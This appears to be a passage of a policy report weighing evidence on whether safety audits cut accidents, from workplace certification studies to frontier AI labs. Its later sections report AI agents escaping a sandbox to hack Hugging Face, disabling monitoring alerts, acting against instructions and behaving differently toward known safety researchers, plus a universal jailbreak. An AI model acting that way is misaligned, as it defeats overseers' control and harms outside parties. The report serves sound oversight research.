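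The next year, the same 46 firms will average ten injuries again. But a firm has to stay below the industry average to remain a member, so more than half of them will leave. If firms that just had a lucky year replace them, the members will always look safer than the industry. A researcher could detect this illusion by tracking all 100 firms, including those that tried the methods and failed to qualify, because their average never changed. An AI scheme that admitted only labs with a clean recent record would create the same illusion.

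### Safer two years before the certificate

OHSAS 18001 has no such entry test, so companies don't get certified because of a lucky year. Safer companies may still be more likely to apply, and a Danish study suggests that this could explain nearly all of the safety advantage of certified companies.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and their risk was 15% lower three years after it. The study also found no fall in the overall number of reportable accidents.

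The early advantage lasted through those five years, whereas one due to luck would have faded, so these workplaces probably were safer. A worker choosing between two Danish employers could reasonably have taken the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, even if certification itself had no effect on safety.

Dyreborg and colleagues point out that some companies may have improved while preparing for the certificate. A company that spent three years preparing might have made all its repairs before the researchers' first measurement. The study would then show no effect, even though the certificate had caused the improvement.

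The study also can't rule out a moderate benefit after certification. The later relative risk divided by the earlier one is

$$\frac{0.85}{0.86} \approx 0.99$$

or a further fall of about 1%. Both figures have wide margins of error, though. A rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a range from an 18% fall to an 18% rise. The American estimate of 20% is just outside that range, but a benefit half as large would fit the Danish data comfortably.

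### Spain's dangerous industries

Companies in dangerous industries have a different reason to want a certificate, which is to reassure people who worry about them. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found signs of this in a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. In construction, 45% of firms were certified and minor accidents averaged 150 per 1,000 employees, compared with 29% and 18 in public administration and education. Across 51 narrower industries, those with more minor and serious accidents also tended to have more certified firms.

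Certified firms had 13% fewer minor accidents per employee overall, a difference small enough to be chance. In construction the difference was 44%, and it was similar in chemicals and one other group of manufacturers. But certified firms in these industries were also bigger, and bigger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. When the researchers allowed for industry and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents. Certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

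The survey's figures on deaths are weak evidence that certificates are dangerous. Certified firms averaged 0.59 deaths per 1,000 employees, against 0.05 at uncertified firms, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers appear to have averaged the firms' own rates, so one death at a five-person firm would count as 200 per 1,000. Six such deaths would more than account for the certified firms' average. The paper's tables also conflict. For one group of service firms, one table gives 1.34 deaths per 1,000 employees, while another gives 0.013 for the certified firms and zero for the rest.

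The data on certificates are also questionable. In the survey, more than a third of the firms reported having one, even though over a quarter had fewer than ten employees. The researchers interviewed managers and checked their answers against other records when they could. If some managers wrongly thought their firm had a certificate, any real difference between certified and uncertified firms would look smaller than it was.

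### Why the studies may disagree

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, United States | Changes at certified and matched uncertified workplaces | Safer beforehand, then 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Dyreborg and colleagues, Denmark | Severe accidents before and after certification, relative to similar workplaces | 14% lower risk two years before, 15% lower three years after |
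| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, Spain | Certified and uncertified firms in one survey | Only a loose relation with accident rates |

The Spanish study provides the weakest evidence about cause and effect, because a single survey can't show whether a firm was already safer before it got the certificate. The other two studies followed workplaces over time, so their conflicting results are harder to explain.

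*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) notes that Denmark exempted certified workplaces from visits by the labour inspectorate. This may partly explain why the Danish study found no change, because certification could have prevented about as many accidents as the missing inspections would have. If so, the study measured the effect of replacing inspections with certificates, not of adding certificates to inspections. A government that excused audited AI labs from its own checks would also risk cancelling out any safety gain from the audits.

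The studies also measured injuries differently. The American figures come from employers' reports to a government survey, so changes in record-keeping could bias them in either direction, as in the studies of inspections. The Danish figures come from a national insurance register, which depends less on employers' record-keeping.

Other American evidence also favours certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 manufacturers and found that their safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with complex, tightly connected operations, where one failure can quickly cause another, which is encouraging for high-hazard industries. However, Madsen and colleagues explain that the study measured safety by counting violations, which may fall because there is less danger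 or just because compliance is better.

The same certificate may also work at some companies but not others. Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2020), in *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that results depend on conditions inside the company, including how well it integrates the safety system into its ordinary work. Differences in the share of companies that use the system, rather than only maintain it, could explain an average effect of 20% in one country and almost nothing in another.

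There is fairly good evidence that certified workplaces in the United States and Denmark are safer than average, but the evidence that certification made them safer is mixed. Certification could plausibly reduce ordinary accidents by anywhere from nothing to about a fifth.

### Good procedures and missing guards

Madsen and colleagues (2022) studied the steps between certification and fewer accidents. In theory, the auditor finds weak procedures, the company improves them, the better procedures protect people in practice, and fewer people get hurt. Most earlier researchers had measured only certification and accidents.

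The study used a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, which asked managers and employee representatives about procedural work, such as assessing risks and involving senior managers, and practical work, such as preventing accidents or reducing physical strain. Certified workplaces scored higher on both, so most of them were doing more than paperwork. The answers were self-reported, though, and respondents at certified workplaces may have felt some pressure to give favorable ones.

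A small group of certified workplaces, however, did considerably less about safety than uncertified ones. Another small group scored high on procedures but low on practical prevention, which the researchers think could be "window dressing". This is Power's decoupling, and the survey suggests it affects a minority of certified companies.

A minority of companies can still matter a great deal if it includes the most dangerous sites. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether a company is in that minority, and neither can an auditor who reads the risk assessment but never inspects the machine.

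### Paperwork for the auditor

In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, Blewett and O'Keeffe examined audits of safety systems in South Australia and argued that auditing had become a ritual, with companies producing paperwork for the audit and losing sight of safety as they prepared for it. They also described audits in which workers took little part, the criteria were confusing, or the auditor lacked skill or independence. They did not count how often these problems occurred.

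One of their complaints is that scoring a site out of 100 gives managers a reason to work on the score. Allford, in *The process safety audit*, adds that a good score can affect individual staff members' pay, so people argue about points instead of discussing hazards. Allford also mentions published advice for companies on how to "take control of an audit away from the auditors".

An audit score can rise even as a site becomes more dangerous. In a hypothetical audit with 50 equally weighted questions, 48 are about documents and two are about whether the pressure valves work. A site that passes every document question but has two broken valves scores 96%, while a site with working valves and five missing forms scores 90%. Few auditors would design an audit this crude, but a longer questionnaire can have the same flaw if most of its questions are about things that are easy to document.

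Allford cites a related criticism from an Australian government commission, which said in 2001 that audit tools lead people to concentrate on tangible hazards and neglect hidden health risks that develop over years. Allford compares these risks with the hidden weaknesses behind major accidents. Ordinary bias can also make auditors miss things. They may look hardest at problems they have found at other sites, or at whatever is loud, recent and easy to interpret.

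An audit's effect depends on the corrective actions that follow. Suppose an auditor finds that supervisors haven't signed a third of a plant's permits for welding near fuel lines. The company can tell them to sign every permit and have perfect records within a week. But if they hadn't signed because each covers four work sites, they will now sign permits for work they haven't checked. Hiring another supervisor would make the welding safer, but it would add a salary, and the next auditor might see no difference between the two fixes.

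Bateman writes in the New Zealand magazine Safeguard that Ben Hutchinson, who studies how audits fail, found that audits weren't effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and that they were better at providing reassurance than at finding and fixing serious problems.

Audits may also suit some organisations better than others. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) describes a 1990s study of a safety rating system at a petrochemical company. The researchers were fairly positive about audits but thought the system suited organisations that already run on paperwork. They expected it to work less well where staff constantly have to improvise. A leading AI lab is probably closer to the second kind, because it may replace its best model within a few months.

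### Texas City, Buncefield and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later examined safety at all of BP's American refineries, and Allford quotes its finding that "the principal focus of audits was with compliance". The auditors verified that the refineries had the management systems the law required. BP didn't appear to use the audits to ensure that those systems were making the refineries as safe as it wanted, or to compare the refineries with the best in the industry.

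Later that year, a huge fire broke out at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found much the same weakness there. Auditors had asked whether a safety system was in place, but hadn't tested its quality or checked whether anyone was using it.

In both cases, a company could have had an accurate audit report and a dangerous site. Allford writes that operators of hazardous plants tend to check whether they do what they say they do, and pay less attention to what they should be doing. An AI lab's compliance audit has the same limit because it is designed to check only whether the lab keeps its commitments.

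The evidence only partly applies to AI labs, because Allford's paper is mainly about companies that audit themselves. It reports a survey of large European operators in which over half used only their own staff from other sites as auditors. Outsiders might have been less willing to accept a system on paper. But the panel mainly criticized the questions the auditors asked, and an independent auditor can ask the wrong questions too. The panel recommended a more effective audit system.

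Deepwater Horizon shows how much an audit of a management system can leave out. In April 2010, gas escaped from the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. Le Coze and Dupré use the official Chief Counsel's report to sort the causes into five areas:

- **The hazard itself.** The crew was drilling into rock under high pressure, and gas could force its way up the well.
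- **The barriers.** The cement and the blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well, both failed.
- **The crew's working conditions.** There were problems with how the equipment displayed information and handled alarms.
- **The companies.** BP, Transocean and Halliburton had to coordinate their work under pressure of time and cost.
- **The regulator.** It had a conflict between safety and developing the industry, and its technical expertise was in question.

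An auditor checking one company's procedures would see only some of this. Another firm might be responsible for the cement, and a policy document wouldn't show a misleading alarm display. Le Coze and Dupré argue that audits describe how an organisation is structured, while disasters develop from the way its people, machines and partners interact. They recall that French regulators, after reading a detailed accident investigation, asked why nobody did this kind of work beforehand. Such work would need engineers, psychologists and sociologists as well as auditors, and much more time.

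### Minor injuries and major accidents

A site's injury rate, which people often use to judge its safety, is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Most workplace injuries are cuts, falls and strains, while a refinery explodes when something flammable escapes and several barriers fail. Better gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. Safety engineers call the two problems personal safety and process safety, and Allford reports a general perception that companies have done better on personal safety.

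Disasters are so much rarer than minor injuries that an increase in their risk is hard to notice. If poor maintenance doubled a plant's yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from 99% to 98%. Over the same ten years, the company might cut minor injuries from 30 a year to 15. Its records would then show a great improvement in safety, despite the higher risk of an explosion.

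A manager who can fund only one project also has a reason to choose the handrails. Staff and auditors will see the results within a year, while nobody may ever know whether replacing the pipe made a difference.

This limits what we can conclude about AI from the certification studies. Even if the American estimate is right and certificates prevent a fifth of ordinary injuries and illnesses, they might prevent a larger share of major accidents, or none. Frontier safety frameworks mainly address rare catastrophes. If a lab's chatbot gave fewer rude or inaccurate answers, that wouldn't show that the lab's safeguards against weapons development had become stronger.

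### Judging audits by the disasters they missed

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 major accident reports for places where investigators said an audit could have made a difference. They found nine kinds of failure, in four groups. In some cases, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In others, a known problem got worse and the audit didn't lead to timely action, or people were confused about what the audit was for.

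In the last group, auditors concentrated on paperwork and paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some audits "failed silently", meaning the auditor missed a threat and praised the site's performance. A silent failure may be worse than no audit, because it gives a manager who had doubts about the site a reason to set them aside.

The 44 cases overrepresent audit failures, because investigators write reports only after disasters. When an auditor prevents an explosion by persuading a company to replace a failing valve, there is no accident to investigate, so the success usually goes unrecorded.

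Investigators also know that an accident happened. A warning that looks obvious in their report may have been one of hundreds that managers received that year. Le Coze and Dupré quote a remark that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time". If that is right, investigators could find poor audits at almost any company they examined closely, including those that never have a major accident.

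Accident reports alone can't show whether the style of audit made a difference, because they don't cover the plants that had no disaster. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plants have a disaster, and investigators find that auditors at nine of the ten had concentrated on paperwork. If auditors at 891 of the other 990 plants did the same, then 9 of the 900 plants with paperwork audits had a disaster, as did 1 of the other 100. Both rates are 1%, so the style of audit made no apparent difference. But if only 495 of the other 990 plants had paperwork audits, the rates are 9 in 504 and 1 in 496, and plants with paperwork audits were nearly nine times as likely to have a disaster.

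The objection weakens any claim that audits cause disasters, or that a better audit would have stopped a particular one. Other findings still hold. The Texas City panel could establish what BP's audits covered without explaining what caused the explosion. The accidents also prove that a site can pass an audit and still be extremely dangerous, though they can't show how often this happens.

The certification studies avoid the problem of hindsight because they compare groups of workplaces, most of which never had a disaster. But nearly all the accidents they count are ordinary ones. To learn whether audits prevent explosions, researchers would have to choose many hazardous plants in advance, record how thoroughly each was audited, and follow them for many years. At a rate of one explosion per 1,000 plants a year, 500 plants would have about five explosions in a decade, which is too few to detect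 a difference between good and bad audits unless it was very large.

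## Whether danger at AI labs has fallen, and what study could tell

There are only a dozen or so leading AI labs, too few for the kind of study that could follow 500 hazardous plants for a decade, and nobody measures the labs' residual risk directly. The available evidence covers the models' dangerous abilities, the strength of their safeguards, recorded misuse and serious incidents. It doesn't suggest that danger has fallen overall. Models have become more capable of harm. Some safeguards have become much harder to break, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents that it called "unprecedented".

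### What the models are able to do

OpenAI's ratings of the cybersecurity risk from its own models have risen. In February 2026, it rated a model "high" for the first time. According to Fortune, this meant the company thought the model could facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale. Six months later, the company had found that Astra posed potentially critical cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

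A company can raise a rating because it has become more cautious, so ratings alone prove little. But outside tests show the same trend. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities.

Progress in general ability also seems to be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, although METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

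OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking models' general ability by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and agreeing on limits that labs won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses improvements made after the first stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a lab could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable.

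No measure of ability accounts for safeguards. This omission matters less inside a lab, where staff often test models with some safeguards off, so a model's raw ability may closely approximate the danger it poses there.

### How long safeguards hold out

The UK AI Security Institute has the best trend data on safeguards against misuse. It records how much effort its experts need to jailbreak models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the later model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. An attack that took ten minutes on the first model would take nearly seven hours on the second.

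This is the most encouraging figure on any of the four measures, because it comes from outsiders who were trying to break the safeguard. But it compares only two models, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that the institute's experts have since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

Expert effort measures how hard the first successful attack is. If the attacker then posts the method online, many others can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it. The figure also applies only to the safeguards the experts attacked. A lab with an excellent filter against questions about biological weapons can still have a test environment that its own agents can escape.

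### Misuse that somebody noticed

Nobody has good figures on how often people misuse AI. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of the harm "remains limited". AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors, including groups associated with governments, use AI to help with cyber operations. This evidence shows that misuse happens, but not whether it is becoming more or less common.

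A company's count of banned accounts can't show by itself whether danger has fallen. The count could rise because the company gained customers or got better at catching offenders. It could also fall without any benefit to the public. Suppose a lab's new filter drives away 100 fraudsters, and all of them switch to a model they can download and run themselves. Recorded misuse at the lab falls by 100 cases, but the number of victims stays the same.

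### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and hacked into the platform. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The company announced the incident on 21 July 2026.

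Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, became much more active online in June, and started hacking other companies in July. They campaign against building superhuman AI and treat the episode as support for their case.

OpenAI's published commitments only partly covered this kind of danger. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for a model rated "high", but during development only for one rated "critical". The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so an auditor checking this rule on the day of the break-in might have found no violation unless OpenAI had already rated their model "critical".

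The two commitments that the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking were more directly related to the problem. One concerned safeguards against deception and sabotage. The other concerned loss-of-control tiers, which were missing from the safety documents for GPT-5.6, a model OpenAI previewed in June.

An audit in June could therefore have helped, but only if the auditor had tested whether an agent could get out of the sandbox. A review of procedures might have found the missing tiers, but finding the most important flaw required that test.

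### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, sets out the main allegations:

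- The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting.
- In the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped the sandbox.
- OpenAI flouted its own policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards.
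- OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the company then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the ones he considers risky, and pay $2,500 per violation. He is suing under California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law.

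OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the incident. It has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. It also says the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

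A compliance auditor could have caught OpenAI breaking its own policies, but would have had nothing to report if those policies allowed staff to remove safeguards during testing. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld information, answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. An auditor who already had the right to see internal records might have learned more than he did.

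### Why 80 is hard to interpret

OpenAI is right that other labs have had serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also took real-world actions against its instructions. Anthropic said the model showed "motivated reasoning", holding on to an initial belief that it was in a simulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Incidents at other labs are not evidence that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

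Comparing the labs' incident totals would require a common definition of an incident and a measure of how much the agents did. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's phrase "80 known incidents". If a lab had 80 incidents in ten million agent runs, its rate would be 8 per million. A smaller lab with 20 incidents in one million runs would have a rate of 20 per million, two and a half times as high despite its lower total.

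A count of known incidents also depends on how well the lab monitors its systems. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A lab with this problem could miss its worst incidents. If it then repaired the monitoring, its count would go up, just as recorded injuries rise when an inspector makes a factory keep better logs.

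Governments can't yet fill the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available through the end of August, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Who noticed 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) seems to show that internal monitoring makes a large difference. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out malicious misuse, scams and copyright disputes. They then searched the reports for keywords suggesting that the organisation had done what the EU's AI Act, American federal guidance and European privacy law call for once an AI system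 is in use.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456.

| | Found by internal monitoring | Found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 24 | 456 |
| At least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring duty | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with American guidance | 95.8% | 58.1% |

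The gap in the EU row is far too large to be due to chance, but much of it comes from how the researchers defined compliance. They used the way an organisation detected an incident as evidence of whether it monitored its system, so an organisation that found a fault through monitoring was very likely to be scored as monitoring. The comparison with American guidance is less extreme, and that guidance also covers matters such as withdrawing a faulty system, but it includes monitoring too.

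Mumtaz and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. Organisations that monitor their systems may be generally better run, which is a selection effect. The database also probably misses many incidents that a company catches and fixes before anyone outside hears of them. If a company quietly fixed 90 of its 100 faults and the other ten reached the newspapers, its monitoring would appear from the database to have caught nothing.

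The study has further limits as evidence about frontier labs. Most of its incidents concern AI systems in use in areas such as hiring, healthcare and policing. The EU adopted its act only in June 2024, so for many incidents the coding shows whether an organisation happened to do what a later law would require. The researchers also measured compliance, not whether monitored systems hurt fewer people.

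### Six weeks' delay, two or three days' difference

Forecasters have made a rare attempt to quantify what a lab's safety measure achieves. In late November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

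The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week delay using its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with existing models, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts in January, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

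Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days. A short wait that applies to every new model can matter more than a longer delay that happens once:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
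|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also finds that waiting has a modest effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so its similar results check the arithmetic more than the assumptions.

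Those assumptions strongly affect the forecast. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured gain is real, and the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and colleagues warn that their latest modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. An estimate of the difference a delay makes may be steadier than the forecast dates, because the same error affects the forecast both with and without the delay. Even so, the choice between two days and three deserves little weight.

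The more serious limitation is that the estimate measures days, while Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. The estimate would be two or three days whether the company used the six weeks to halve the chance that thieves steal its next model or achieved nothing in that time.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, since a delay can erase a good part of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. But the delay may have slowed Anthropic less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the period on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check its earlier schedule and report whether the start date had moved.

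### Twelve labs are too few

The obvious way to find out whether audits predict safety is to rank labs by their audit results, rank them again by some measure of danger, and see whether the rankings agree. Suppose all twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 took part. If $d$ is the difference between a lab's two ranks, the rank correlation for $n$ labs is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

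With twelve labs, Spearman's rank correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/286$, where $d$ is the difference between a lab's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings match perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation has to reach about 0.59, so the squared differences can total at most 118.

If audits were a moderately good guide to danger, with a true correlation of 0.4, this test would have less than a one in four chance of producing a significant result with twelve labs. It would need nearly 50 labs for an 80% chance. If most labs "substantially complied", many would also have the same audit result. Even a significant correlation couldn't separate the effect of the audit from a selection effect.

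Counting catastrophes is even less practical. As an illustration, suppose audited labs have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and unaudited ones have a 2% chance. Nobody knows the real rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of lab-years needed in each group is about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[(0.01)(0.99)+(0.02)(0.98)\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

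With six labs in each group, that would take almost 400 years.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If twelve labs went three years without a catastrophe, those 36 lab-years would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 8% per lab.

Serious incidents short of a catastrophe are more common, so researchers need fewer lab-years to compare them. The rates in this table are also invented:

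| Yearly rate per lab: unaudited and audited | Lab-years needed per group | Time with six labs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% chance of a catastrophe | 2,300 | Almost 400 years |
| 4 and 3.6 serious incidents | 370 | 62 years |
| 4 and 3.2 serious incidents | 88 | 15 years |
| 4 and 2 serious incidents | 12 | 2 years |

If AI audits had about the same effect as workplace inspections, which probably cut injuries by less than 10%, a comparison of labs would need more than 60 years to detect the effect. Only a very large effect would be visible soon. This estimate is optimistic because it treats incidents as independent. One flaw in a test environment can produce dozens in a week, which makes the counts much noisier.

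### Randomising systems instead of labs

A more practical study would compare systems within each lab. Each lab has many systems that auditors could examine separately, such as its filter for cyber requests, the sandbox where it tests agents, the storage for its model weights and the tools that monitor its internal agents. If twelve labs each listed ten such systems, researchers could compare 120 systems instead of twelve companies.

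A statistician outside the labs would then randomly choose five systems at each lab for an audit in the first six months. The other five would have theirs afterwards. Every system would get an audit, so labs might object less than they would to a study that never audited half the systems. Each lab would also have systems in both groups, so a safer lab couldn't distort the comparison.

At the end of the six months, before the second round of audits, a different team would attack all 120 systems without knowing which ones the auditors had examined. It might have 20 expert hours for each filter and 40 for each sandbox, and would record whether it broke in. The researchers would publish these time limits, the definition of a break-in and the planned analysis before drawing lots. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and report the one that looked best.

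Suppose the attackers broke half of the systems still waiting for an audit and a quarter of the audited ones. The study would need about 55 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and it would have 60. If only five labs took part, each group would have 25 systems, and the study could reliably detect an effect only if the audits cut the share of broken systems from 50% to about 15%.

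The second team could also check the auditors, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, by repeating a random fifth of their tests. This would show whether a poor result came from inaccurate audits or from problems that the auditors correctly identified but the lab never fixed. Researchers should compare the systems in the groups they were originally drawn into, even if some audits ran late. If they counted only completed audits, a lab could improve its results by delaying the difficult ones.

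### What could go wrong

Good advice from an audit would spread to systems still waiting for one. An engineer who learned from an auditor how an agent could escape one sandbox would probably fix the others as well. This would improve safety, but the study would underestimate how much the audits helped because the waiting systems would improve too. Researchers could reduce the problem by putting closely related systems in the same group, but they would then have fewer independent units to compare.

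Labs might also prepare for the attackers. If staff knew the second team would spend 20 hours on a filter, they could strengthen it against the attacks experts usually try first. The team would therefore need to keep some of its methods secret and attack at an unannounced time. It would also need to disguise its accounts, since some models behave differently with well-known safety researchers.

The industry could afford the cost, though it is high for a research project. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited kind of audit, the first 60 audits would cost $18–36 million, excluding the attackers' pay. Finding enough auditors could be harder than paying for them, because few organisations do this work and they would need to finish 60 audits in six months.

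Making a dangerous system wait for an audit also raises an ethical problem. Labs should be free to repair any fault they know about, whichever group the system is in, and to take a system out of the draw if it needs an urgent audit. The study would then lose some of the most dangerous cases.

Its largest weakness is that it would test systems, not decisions. The worst risks may come from a lab's choice to release a model, train a more powerful one or ignore a warning, and a lab makes few of those choices. Finding that a sandbox withstands 40 hours of attack is encouraging, but it can't show what executives would do if the sandbox failed the day before a launch.

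### What Illinois could add

The yearly audit duty in Illinois starts on 1 January 2028 and covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Researchers could use the new duty as a natural experiment, in which a law creates the comparison. They would measure how labs above the revenue line changed after the duty began and subtract the change at labs below it:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{covered}_{\text{after}} - \text{covered}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{exempt}_{\text{after}} - \text{exempt}_{\text{before}})$$

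If attackers broke 50% of covered labs' systems before the law and 35% afterwards, while the share at exempt labs fell from 50% to 45%, the law's estimated effect would be a drop of 10 percentage points (15 minus 5). Subtracting the exempt labs' drop removes improvements that every lab made, for instance because someone published a better filter.

Comparing covered and exempt labs before and after the Illinois duty starts works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful because the exempt labs are smaller and may have less capable models. There are also too few labs close to $500 million to copy the workplace study that compared sites just above and below a cutoff. Covered labs know when the duty starts and can fix problems early, so part of the benefit could appear before that date. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised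 to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty starts.

Randomising the timing of audits would make the law more useful for research. Each covered lab needs an audit every year, but labs could agree to let a lottery decide which of them are audited early in 2028 and which late. Researchers could then compare the two halves of the year. With so few labs, they would still do better to measure many systems at each lab than to count incidents. Incident data could serve as a secondary outcome if all labs had to report it in the same way. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and Lifland supports the idea.

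Any version of this study needs measurements taken before the audits begin. For the Illinois law, an outside team would have to attack the labs' systems during 2027, with tests it could repeat in 2028 and 2029. The law doesn't fund such a team or require labs to give it access.
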